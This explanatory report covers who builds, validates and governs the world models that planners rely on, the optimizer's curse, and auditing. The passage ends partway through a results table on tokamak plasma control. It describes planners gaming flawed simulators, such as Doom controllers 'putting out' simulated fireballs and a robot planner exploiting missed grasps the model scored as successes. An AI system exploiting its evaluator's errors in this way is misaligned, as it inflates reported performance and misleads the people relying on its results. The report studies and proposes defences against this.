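# Who builds and who checks the world models that planning AI systems rely on

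## World models, planners and the people responsible for them

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an action. Engineers can write one by hand, or a computer can learn one from data. A planner uses those predictions to choose what to do. It either searches for the actions that score best according to the world model or learns through training to produce them. Engineers and officials pair world models with planners, sometimes human ones, in fusion research, stock ordering, electricity grids, automated driving, climate policy, epidemic response and banking. Because the planner relies on predicted results, an error in the model can be the reason it picks an action. It therefore matters who built the model, who checked it and against what evidence, and who can stop its use.

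Suppose a warehouse has a few hundred orders to ship each day, a dozen forklifts and four loading docks. The world model takes a proposed schedule (this forklift fetches that pallet, then drives to dock 2) and predicts when each lorry will leave. The planner generates thousands of schedules, runs each one through the model and returns the one with the earliest predicted departures. It has no other information about the warehouse floor. If the model wrongly predicts that two forklifts can pass each other in a narrow aisle, schedules that send two forklifts down that aisle will look fast, and the planner will tend to return one of them.

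In 1943, before computers could use a world model, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions in it before taking them. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They count planners as one kind of world model, alongside simulators and "renderers", which generate images or video of a scene. But it is useful to distinguish the planner from the model, because either can fail without the other and different people may be responsible for each.

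### Simulators, learned models, emulators and digital twins

In an engineered simulator, people write the rules. Someone types in the forklift's top speed, its turning circle and the width of each aisle, and a reviewer can look up and dispute any of these numbers. But every new building requires slow, specialist work.

A learned model bases its predictions on records of what happened, such as a year of forklift logs. It is quicker to build and update, but it has no line of code for the width of an aisle, so a reviewer mostly has to judge it by its behaviour. Its predictions also depend heavily on what the logs contain. If no driver took a particular route, the model's prediction for that route is a guess based on other routes.

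An emulator, or surrogate, is a fast approximation of a slower or more detailed model, and it is often trained on that model's output. Planners create demand for emulators because they may need to test thousands of plans. If a detailed simulation of one warehouse schedule takes ten minutes, then simulating 10,000 schedules one after another takes 69 days. An emulator might get through them in seconds, but it adds its own errors to those of the simulator. Close agreement between the two doesn't show that either matches the real warehouse.

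"Digital twin" is a looser term. It usually means a model of a particular physical thing, such as a specific warehouse or turbine, that its operators keep up to date with data from the thing itself. A twin can have engineered parts, learned parts or both, so a buyer can learn little from the label alone about how the model was built or how good it is.

### Three uses of a model

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between using a simulated environment to train a system, to test one, and to guide a real decision. The same error in the environment causes different harm in each case.

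In training, a system practises inside the model, as when a warehouse robot learns to handle unfamiliar objects in a digital twin before it enters the building. The robot can learn habits from the model's mistakes and keep them after training ends. In testing, a system has to perform well inside the model to pass, and the model's mistakes can let a bad system through. In live use, someone acts directly on the model's predictions, as when a fire commander at 2 a.m. tries out evacuation routes in the model before issuing the order. A mistake can then do harm the same night, although an experienced commander may notice that a suggested road makes no sense.

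Using the same model for both training and testing is worse than using it for only one of them. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it may learn to drive too fast on wet roads and would still score well when tested in the same model. No amount of further testing in that model would reveal the fault.

### Builder, data supplier, validator, user and authority

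Five roles come up wherever people rely on such models. In the warehouse they might look like this:

- The builder is the software firm that writes or trains the model.
- The data supplier is the warehouse company, whose scanners and forklifts produce the logs.
- The validator is whoever compares predicted departure times with real ones and reports the result.
- The user is the shift manager who runs the schedule.
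- The authority is the person or body that can take the scheduler out of service, perhaps the site's safety officer, perhaps a regulator.

One organisation often holds several of these roles. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle. The agency needs to know how the shuttle behaves in rare and dangerous situations, and simulation is often the only practical way to find out. But the most useful simulator is often the vendor's own, because it contains proprietary details of the shuttle's sensors and known failures. Without access to it, or to an independently validated alternative, the agency depends on the vendor both to build the system and to validate it. The brief asks for the test conditions to be defined independently, as well as for the tests to be run independently. This seems right, since a vendor who chooses the conditions,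 such as the weather, can mislead the buyer even when the tester is honest.

The supply of data is also concentrated. Video is plentiful, but records that pair an action with its result mostly come from firms that already run fleets of machines. The people who wrote the brief have a stake in the field. Their institute has taken money from Nvidia and Google, which both make world models, and one of them, Fei-Fei Li, heads World Labs, a start-up that also makes them. Their call for public funding of the field is compatible with those interests, but their call for independent checks, if anything, goes against them.

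Older engineering institutions have had longer to split the roles. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), a project defines the criteria that its model must meet, and a delegated technical authority approves them. The Pentagon goes further for simulations of foreign weapons. According to guidance from DOT&E, its office for operational testing, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final word on whether such a simulation represents the weapon properly in major programmes under the office's oversight. A team developing a missile defence in one of these programmes therefore cannot give final approval to its own simulation of an enemy missile.

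### A model as a governed object

An organisation governs a model when it treats the model as an asset it has to account for. The model has a named owner, a stated purpose, a version history and a record of who checked it, when and against what. For example, the U.S. Army regulation *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025) assigns responsibilities, establishes registries and catalogues of models, and has separate chapters on checking models and on configuration management (controlling changes between versions).

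A registry's version history can help people notice when an approval no longer applies. Suppose a validator approves version 3 of the warehouse model in March for a single-storey building. In June, the builder retrains it on new logs and the company installs it in a building with lifts. Retraining can change every prediction, and the lifts are outside the model's stated purpose, so the March approval covers neither the new version nor its new use.

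Engineers divide the checking into two jobs. Verification means checking that the builders made the model they intended. For example, if the specification gives forklifts a top speed of 10 km/h, the code should apply that limit. Validation means checking that the model's behaviour matches the real system closely enough for a stated use, for example that lorries leave when the model predicts. A model can pass verification and fail validation, for instance because real drivers slow down at corners and the specification omitted this. Some fields use the two terms differently.

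The phrase "for a stated use" matters because a model that predicts the day's total shipments well may be useless for deciding which forklift goes first. For this reason, climate scientists speak of a model's adequacy for purpose. The US Department of Defense's instruction *DoDI 5000.61* (2024) adds a third step, accreditation, which is a formal decision to accept a model for a specific purpose. Its rules apply to the data that go with a model as well as to the model.

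Standards of this kind can still leave it unclear who is responsible. According to NASA's companion handbook to the previous edition of its standard, that edition specified what a modelling team should do, but not how to do it or who was responsible.

### The optimizer's curse

A model's errors matter more when a planner uses it than when a person does. A manager who uses the model to evaluate one schedule she already had in mind gets a prediction that may be too high or too low. If the model has no general bias, these errors will average out over the year, and she may also spot an absurd prediction. A planner compares thousands of schedules and returns the one with the highest score, which favours schedules the model overrates as well as good ones. When a planner builds a long sequence of actions, or trains for a long time in one model, this effect grows into what AI researchers call model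 exploitation.

The simplest form of the problem needs no AI at all. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten plans are each truly worth 100, and the model estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 10. Any single estimate is right on average. But the highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winning plan looks worth about 115. With more plans the gap widens:

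| Plans compared | Highest error, on average (standard deviations) | Apparent value of the winner | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 108.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 115.4 | 100 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 130.4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 132.4 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 138.5 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 148.6 | 100 |

The first two rows follow Smith and Winkler's own examples. The values for 500, 10,000 and a million draws come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014), which also warns against the popular shortcut √(2 log n). That shortcut would put the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans at 137. So using a faster computer to run the same model on more plans raises the promised value from 132 to 149 without improving anything in the warehouse.

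The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out. Write V for estimates and v for true values, let *w* be the plan with the highest estimate and *b* the plan that is truly best. Then

V(w) − v(w) ≥ V(w) − v(b) ≥ V(b) − v(b).

The left step holds because *b* is truly at least as good as *w*, and the right step because *w* has the highest estimate. The last term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first term, which is the disappointment, must average at least zero.

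Ten identical plans are the worst case, and real plans differ. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with evenly spaced true values. If the plans are worth 90, 100 and 110 in the units used above, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and still overstates the value of its choice by 5.4 on average. The original paper gave this figure as 2.2. Tim Nieman, a reader at an engineering consultancy, caught the mistake. In their correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to an error in their simulation model.

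Errors that all plans share do less harm than errors that affect only a few, such as the one about the narrow aisle. If the model misjudges how long it takes to load a lorry, every schedule shifts by a similar amount and their ranking stays the same. Thousands of near-identical schedules will share most of their errors, so the table overstates the problem for them.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that a chooser can overestimate the value of decisions without necessarily making bad decisions. With the ten identical plans, any choice is as good as another, but whoever budgeted for 115 will fall short. Gelman's work with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu concerned many small either-or choices instead of one large one, and the overstatement adds up across them. With two equal options, it averages 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error per choice, so a hundred independent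 choices in a shift overstate the total by an average of 56 times the standard deviation of a single estimate's error.

### Corrections and what they assume

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what one believed beforehand. Suppose the true values of plans vary around a mean *m* with standard deviation τ, and the model's errors have standard deviation σ. With normal distributions, the corrected value is

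m + k × (estimate − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The planner then ranks plans by corrected value. If the plans' true values typically vary by 5 around 100 and the model errs by 10, then k is 0.2 and an estimate of 132 shrinks to about 106. If all plans are truly equal, k is zero and every estimate shrinks to 100.

The correction can also change which plan is chosen. If true values vary by 10 around 100, a plan A estimated at 120 with an error of 20 is corrected to 104, while a plan B estimated at 115 with an error of 5 is corrected to 112. B becomes the better choice because its estimate is more reliable. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that ranking plans by corrected values leads to better decisions on average, as well as estimates that are right on average.

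All of this holds only if *m*, τ and σ are right. Ben-Haim objects to the method by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions. Someone who assumes that plans differ enormously makes k nearly 1 and gets almost no correction. Smith and Winkler suggest estimating the spread partly from the estimates themselves. This helps when there are many comparable plans, but a planner is good at finding plans unlike any the warehouse has tried, and it does not help much with those.

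Another remedy is to choose the plan with one estimate and value it with a second, independent one. If the second estimate is unbiased, the average disappointment is zero. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how much this remedy depends on the second estimate being unbiased. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 had used a predictive model to estimate what the new decisions would have achieved. Some of those papers defended this by citing the accuracy of their models, or the use of separate models trained on separate halves of the data.

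To test such defences, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. Using the published method, they still estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range claimed for real programmes in earlier papers.

Splitting the data fails because the two halves can share a bias. Suppose the warehouse has a slow side door that drivers rarely use. With few records of that door, a learned model will usually pull its prediction towards the average, which makes the door look faster than it is. A second model, trained on the other half of the data, makes the same error. The planner picks the side door, and the second model also predicts that it will be fast. Smith and Winkler's formula does not account for this bias either, because it assumes the errors are unbiased noise.

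A new plan can be tested with evidence from outside the model. If the warehouse once assigned its schedules at random, an analyst can find the days on which the old schedule happened to match the new plan, weight them by how likely the match was, and see what actually happened. After Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the team behind one of the refugee algorithms, the team estimated the algorithm's gains without a predictive model. The programme may well work, even though the earlier figures were poor evidence for it. But with thousands of possible schedules, few past days will match, and most companies never assigned anything at random. The warehouse would have to try the new scheduler on some days and the old one on others, with the agreement of somebody who has authority over the floor.

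## How planners exploit errors in a learned simulator

A learned copy of a video game is easy to check, because anyone who makes a plan in it can try the plan in the original game a few seconds later and compare the scores. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this with a scene from the shooting game Doom in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. The phrase "model exploitation" became common after their paper, and the experiment is still the standard example.

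### The Doom experiment

In the scene, monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They used the recordings to train one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to take the current 64 numbers and the player's move, and predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The second network could then run as a game without the original software. They trained a small controller inside it by an evolutionary method, which tries many variants, keeps those that survive longest and varies them again.

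In early runs the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or that put out fireballs as they began to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. The learned game was only approximate, and got even the number of monsters wrong. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player read the game engine's memory. And the model had learned from recordings of random play. A random player survives for about 210 steps, so the recordings can have contained very little about play beyond 1,000 steps.

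Their remedy was to make the learned game less predictable. At each step the network gives probabilities for many possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how often the simulator picks an unlikely one. Near zero, it almost always picks the likeliest. Above 1, it picks unlikely frames more often than the network's own probabilities warrant. A longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), gives the scores of controllers trained at five temperatures, with the spread between games after each average:

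| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

Someone who saw only the scores in the learned game would have chosen 0.10, but the controller trained at that setting did slightly worse in the real game than random movement.

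The failure in the 0.10 row differs somewhat from the vanishing fireballs. At that temperature, according to *World Models*, the simulated monsters failed to fire no matter what the agent did. The simulator was stuck on the most likely continuation, which at any given moment is presumably that a monster does nothing. Almost any controller would have scored near 2,100, so training couldn't distinguish better controllers from worse ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent exploiting a flaw in the model to win, which fits the early runs better than this row.

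Randomness helped because a trick like putting out fireballs works only if the model responds to certain moves the same way each time. With more noise, the same moves lead to different results, so a controller that relies on them scores badly on average, while plain dodging still works. The noise also made the learned game harder than the real one, which is why the controller trained at a noise setting of 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the learned one. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard and the real score fell, although it varied less from game to game.

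Ha and Schmidhuber could settle on a temperature of 1.15 only because they could test in the real game. The score of 1,092 probably overstates the controller's performance a little, because it is the best of five results and so is subject to the optimizer's curse. Ha and Schmidhuber built the model, trained the controller and ran the tests themselves, but other people had written the game.

### Missed grasps that the model counted as successes

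World models have improved greatly since 2018, but planners still exploit their errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a neural network to plan for a robot arm that has to pick up a cube and put it down at a goal, using only camera images. They used two recent world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM.

The network starts with a blank plan of 25 small movements. The world model predicts where the plan would lead, and a second learned function estimates how far that outcome is from the goal. The network also receives the gradient, which shows how the estimate would change if each movement changed slightly. It then revises the plan and repeats this eight times.

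This takes nine runs of the world model per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest conventional planner tested. The optimizer's curse can still arise with so few comparisons, because the planner was trained for thousands of steps with a reward for lowering the distance predicted by a frozen model. The search for favourable errors therefore took place during training.

In failed attempts with LeWorldModel, Sommer and Schilling found grasps that missed the cube, where the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The model's original data came from an expert who presumably seldom missed, so the data may have included few missed grasps. A better search would not help here, because the model scores the missed grasp as a success.

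To refit the world model, the researchers ran the trained planner in the task environment and collected 3,600 episodes. They trained the model further on an equal mix of these episodes and the original data, then retrained the planner. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM.

These percentages overstate how well the system performs, because an arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time. On a scale where doing nothing scores zero, the scores rise from 83.4 to 88.6 and from 66.6 to 84.8. The LeWorldModel gain is also small, at 2.3 points on the original scale. Each training run is scored on 150 test episodes, so that gain amounts to three or four episodes, although the reported figure is the median of six runs.

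A second round of refitting improved PLDM from 83.25% to 90.33% on the episodes set aside for choosing between rounds, but LeWorldModel fell from 93.00% to 92.75%. The published figures therefore use one round for LeWorldModel and two for PLDM. Sommer and Schilling write that the false grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel, but they give no count, and they say they can't yet predict when exploitation will return. Their test environment was itself a simulator, and a team with a physical arm would have needed 3,600 real attempts per round, many of them failures.

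### Repairing a model by asking which event looks real

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a way to repair the learned model without further interaction with the environment. A person compares two events generated by the model and picks the more realistic one. Most people can do this even if they can't program a robot arm, because they can see that a cube shouldn't jump into a gripper.

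The wording of a question affects whether people catch a model's errors. Suppose the model lets an agent walk through a maze wall. Someone asked which of two routes is better may well pick the one through the wall because it is shorter, and training on that answer would reinforce the error. The same person will reject that route if asked which one is physically plausible.

To learn from the answers, the method uses the probability that the model itself gives to each event. If ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) are the logarithms of those probabilities, the training assumes that

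P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

The method then adjusts the model to make the answers people gave more likely. This raises the probability of events that people accept and lowers the probability of events they reject. To ask fewer questions, the method keeps three versions of the model and asks mostly about situations where their predictions differ.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on small puzzles. In 10-by-10 mazes, a model trained on 500 observed moves predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. Its accuracy rose to 97.2% after 1,600 comparisons chosen by disagreement, and to 93.2% when the comparisons were chosen at random. In 20-by-20 mazes, choosing by disagreement had a smaller advantage, 94.9% against 93.2%. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, comparisons chosen by disagreement improved the model, while random ones made it worse.

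The answers came from a program that knew the true outcome of every move, not from people, so the results don't yet show the effects of human mistakes or boredom. Each comparison also provides little information. Training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 observed moves. The maze results measure how well the model predicts moves, but not whether a planner would find the remaining 3% or so of errors, which is what matters for exploitation.

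### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Each of these repairs left some errors behind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by a team that includes all three of RENEW's authors, concludes that for a large class of problems, a model with errors cannot be safe to plan with, in a precise but limited sense.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each situation. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. Write J for a policy's value in the real environment and J′ for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

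J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

In the warehouse, π might send forklifts round by the wide aisle, and π′ might send two at once down the narrow aisle. The lorries actually leave earlier under π, but the model predicts that they leave earlier under π′.

This definition concerns only the order of the policies, so an error that inflates every value by 10% doesn't make a model exploitable.

The main theorem says that a reversed pair must exist if three conditions hold:

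- The set of policies contains an open subset. This means that it includes some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. If the forklifts take the narrow aisle 30% of the time, then 30.1% and 29.9% must also be available.
- Neither the model nor reality gives every policy the same value.
- The model and reality don't rank the policies identically, ties included.

The theorem rules out a model that ties some policies of different value but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, because two different rankings could disagree only about ties.

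The proof begins with the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so the value changes smoothly as they change. At any policy, we can therefore find the direction of change that raises the value fastest. If this direction differs between the model and reality, some small change raises the real value and lowers the predicted one. The policy reached by making that change and the policy reached by a small step in the opposite direction form a reversed pair.

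The remaining possibility is that the directions agree throughout the open subset. For ratios of polynomials, agreement in one small region extends to all policies. The two rankings would then be identical everywhere, which the third condition rules out.

Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. The theorem doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a fixed list, such as 10,000 written schedules. Some lists are safe, and the paper gives an example with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly. Nobody has found a general test for whether a list is safe.

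### The safe horizon

A reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, so the paper adds a tolerance, ε, and counts a reversal only if the gap is larger than ε both in reality and in the model. It then works out how far ahead a planner can look before such a reversal becomes possible.

The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the model's probability and the real probability that an event follows an action, across all situations, actions and events. It lies between 0 and 1.

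It also needs a measure of how far ahead the planner looks. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than ε can exist as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

If the tolerance ε is 1, which is one step's worth of the highest possible reward, and the model error δ is 0.01, then (1 + ε) is 2, (1 − ε)² is 0 and 4ε/δ is 400. The square root of 0 + 400 is 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

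The formula comes from an older result, the simulation lemma, in a form that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. If h is the effective horizon, the value of any policy in the model differs from its real value by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. If a reversal larger than ε exists, the real gap and the predicted gap add up to more than 2ε. That sum also equals the model's error about π plus its error about π′, and each error is at most B. So a reversal larger than ε requires B to be larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives H.

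Accuracy buys distance slowly. At a tolerance of 1:

| Worst-case model error | Safe horizon (steps) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

A planner needs a model about a hundred times as accurate to look about ten times as far ahead. As a loose comparison, Doom can be treated as having an effective horizon of 2,100 steps, with a reward of 1 for each step survived. The learned game's worst error would then have to be no more than about 0.00002 to rule out reversals of more than 100 steps.

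### What the theorem leaves out

The results assume a finite number of situations and actions, and an agent that can see which situation it is in. They do not cover a robot arm that moves continuously and sees only camera images. Extensions to continuous movement and to agents that cannot fully observe their situation are left to later work.

The error measure, δ, is also very strict. If a model is certain of the wrong outcome in a single situation, δ is 1, even if no sensible policy ever reaches that situation. The safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is then only two steps, however good the model is elsewhere. Nobody can determine δ from a set of logs, because the worst error may be in a situation the logs don't cover.

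The bound can be far too pessimistic in ordinary cases. The paper's examples have three situations and an effective horizon of 10. In one, the model has an error of 0.81 and the largest reversal is 0.66, although the bound allows up to 8.79. In another, the error is smaller, at 0.64, but the largest reversal is 4.35, so where the errors occur can matter more than how large they are. Still, no better general formula exists in terms of δ alone, because the paper also includes a case that reaches the bound exactly.

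More importantly, a reversed pair won't necessarily mislead a planner. The planner might never consider the two policies, or it might reject both in favour of a third that is also good in reality. The theorem shows only that such errors are possible. The Doom and cube experiments are better evidence of how often real planners make them.

Even within the safe horizon, the loss can exceed ε. A reversal counts only if the model also shows a gap larger than ε, so two policies that nearly tie in the model can differ by more than that in reality. In the worked case, the simulation lemma guarantees only that the policy the model ranks first scores within 2 of the best one, out of a possible total of 11.

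### Defences and what they assume

The simplest defence is to plan only a few steps ahead in the model. This assumes that errors build up over a sequence of predictions, which the safe-horizon formula supports, and that something else can evaluate what happens afterwards. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) plan three steps ahead and use a learned estimate of long-run value for the rest. When they lengthened the horizon or optimized each plan for more rounds, scores fell on some tasks, and they suggest that an inaccurate model may be the cause. But the value estimate is also learned, so it can be wrong. A short horizon also doesn't protect against errors that occur within it, such as a missed grasp that the model predicts will succeed.

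Replanning complements short horizons. The system carries out the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again. This works if the system can detect a mistake early and undo it. A forklift can turn round if it finds the aisle blocked, but it can't undo the damage from dropping a pallet. The system must also replan often enough. When the goal was 25 movements away, Sommer and Schilling's arm had 50 movements per episode and carried out all 25 movements of its plan before planning again, so it had one chance to correct a missed grasp. Even with constant replanning, a planner may choose the same bad action each time, because the model's error about that action hasn't changed.

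An ensemble can give some warning of such errors. The builder trains several models that differ in their starting values or their sample of the data, and treats disagreement between their predictions as a sign that the data are thin. But models trained on similar records can share an error, as with the warehouse's slow side door, and then the ensemble gives no warning. RENEW can miss shared errors too, because it directs its questions to where its versions disagree.

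Once builders can measure a model's uncertainty, they can penalise plans that rely on uncertain predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe three well-known methods. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the models' predictions differ. MOReL ends a simulated sequence when the difference passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the data, without measuring uncertainty explicitly. All three methods give up some good plans because good plans can also be unfamiliar.

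The penalty can also lower a planner's scores. When Spieler and Behnke added theirs to the planner TD-MPC2, scores fell in all three groups of tasks. With another planner, BMPC, the penalty helped slightly in two of the three groups. On one robot task, pressing a button, their own method succeeded 67% of the time with the penalty and 100% without it, although with three training runs this difference could be chance.

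In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out a slower problem. If the system that avoids uncertain regions also collects the new data, it never visits those regions, and the model never improves there. They therefore train two policies on one shared model. The main policy loses reward for entering uncertain situations. A second policy, the explorer, gains reward for reaching them, but only if the main policy seems able to return to normal behaviour from there. The explorer acts in short bursts totalling 150 steps of a 500-step episode, and the main policy acts for the rest.

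This seems a sensible way to use a limited number of trials. But the judgement that the main policy could recover relies on a five-step prediction from the same imperfect model. Somebody also has to allow the exploration, which in a warehouse would mean forklifts deliberately taking odd routes during a working shift.

Sommer and Schilling refitted the model on the planner's own failures, which targets the errors that the planner actually uses. *World Models* had already suggested, for harder tasks, repeating the cycle of acting, collecting data and retraining. This approach requires a setting where failures are tolerable, and after each round the planner trains against a changed model and may find new errors. Human comparisons avoid the failures but only catch errors that a person can see, such as a cube that jumps into a gripper. Very few people could tell that a simulated forklift brakes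 8% too quickly.

### Testing a model under optimization

The usual way to check a learned model is to hold back some of the logs and measure how well the model predicts them. In the Doom case, that would have meant testing on more games of random play. The learned game might have done well, since random players seldom make the combination of moves that stops monsters from firing. A model that is wrong in one of 1,000 logged situations is 99.9% accurate on the logs, but if that situation looks rewarding, a planner may steer into it in almost every plan. The validator therefore needs to test the model on the situations the planner seeks out.

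An auditor can't find the errors a planner will exploit by testing the model alone. On the cube task, three planners used LeWorldModel with the same learned estimate of distance to the goal. One succeeded in 67% of attempts, another in 80% and Sommer and Schilling's in 92.7%. Part of that difference comes from the quality of the search, but a good result with one planner is still poor evidence about another. The auditor needs the planner that will be used, its goal, the amount of computation it will have and the exact version of the model. If the company won't share the planner, an auditor can write a substitute and use it to attack the model. This will reveal errors, though perhaps not the ones the real planner would exploit.

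To test whether a planner is exploiting the model's errors, the auditor gives it a range of tasks, records the score the model predicts for each chosen plan, then carries out a sample of those plans for real and compares the scores. In Doom at a temperature of 0.10, the predicted score was 2,086 and the real score was 193. The auditor then repeats the test with a longer horizon or more rounds of search. If predicted scores keep rising while real ones stall or fall, the planner is exploiting the model, and somebody should cap the search at the point where the scores start to diverge.

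The builder shouldn't have the test tasks in advance. If the builder refits the model on failures an auditor found, the next test needs new tasks. Sommer and Schilling followed a similar rule within their own team, choosing between versions on one set of episodes and reporting results on another. They also retrained the planner after each refit, so both the planner and the model need to be approved again after a refit.

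All this requires carrying out the planner's strangest plans. In Doom and on the cube task, that took little computing time because the real environment was also a program. With real forklifts, the auditor might try the odd plans at walking pace or with empty pallets. Where even that is too dangerous, the best substitute is a second simulator that other people have built from other data, which will expose the errors that the two simulators don't share.

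## Fusion control and drug design

A real test costs far more in fusion and drug research than in Doom or on the cube task. A fusion test requires running a large machine, and a drug test requires making a chemical that may never have existed. Researchers in both fields therefore rely heavily on their models and have to choose carefully which plans to try for real.

### A plasma controller trained in a simulator

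A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. The TCV tokamak, at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, has a vessel 1.5 m high and 19 adjustable magnet coils. Researchers use it to study plasmas of different shapes. Engineers usually design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and redo much of this work for each new shape.

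Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one neural network (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). It reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator that rewarded it for keeping the plasma close to a target shape and current. The team then ran it on the TCV tokamak without further tuning.

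Plasma physicists wrote the simulator, FGE. The paper cites a doctoral thesis by one of its own authors, Francesco Carpanese, who wrote it at EPFL, the university that runs the Swiss Plasma Center. FGE uses known equations for the electric currents in the coils and vessel, and for the balance between magnetic force and pressure in the plasma. It does not model how heat and current spread through the plasma. Instead, it describes the plasma's interior with simple curves that depend on the total current and two adjustable numbers, one for pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates in the centre.

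This omission kept the simulator fast enough for training, although the team still ran 5,000 copies in parallel for one to three days. The model was adequate for controlling the plasma's shape but would be no use for predicting how much fusion power a plasma produces.

Nobody could measure the adjustable numbers directly during a run. The training program therefore picked new values for them, and for the plasma's electrical resistance, at the start of each practice run. It drew these values at random from ranges the team had identified in records of earlier TCV experiments. The controller was not given the values, so it had to learn to cope with all of them. The noise in the learned Doom game served a similar purpose, but Ha and Schmidhuber had to choose its level by testing controllers in the real game. The TCV team also added delays and noise to the simulated sensors, and delays and voltage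 offsets to the simulated power supplies.

### Keeping the controller out of badly modelled regions

Degrave and colleagues kept the controller away from regions where they knew FGE represents the plasma poorly, using what they call "learned-region avoidance". If the simulated plasma met certain stopping conditions, the practice run ended and the controller received a large negative reward. It could otherwise earn up to 100 points per second of control, so when a run ended early it also lost the points it could have earned later. Further stopping conditions enforced the machine's operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

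The team also used rewards to avoid a hardware fault. TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero output when a coil's current changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. The simulated power supplies had only a delay and an offset. The team penalised coil currents near zero instead of modelling the fault. The controller learned to raise the voltage when reversing a current, which prevented stuck coils on the real machine.

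The uncertainty penalties in the previous section rely on a computer to estimate where a model is unreliable. Here physicists supplied that information. They may know of a flaw that every model in an ensemble shares, but they can't write a stopping condition for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

The task probably also made exploitation less likely. The reward measured closeness to a target, so no simulated plasma could score better than a perfect match. The controller's effective horizon was short, at 100 steps, or a hundredth of a second. The controller received new sensor readings at every step, so it could correct many of the simulator's errors before they built up.

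### How the controller performed on TCV

The team suggested 5 kA (thousand amperes) for the plasma current and 2 cm for the shape as reasonable limits on the error, although the accuracy needed depends on the experiment. Typical errors (root mean square) were below both limits in all five experiments with a single plasma:

| Experiment on TCV | Error in plasma current (kA) | Error in shape (cm) |
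|---|---|---|
| Basic changes of position, current and shape | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Very tall, narrow plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
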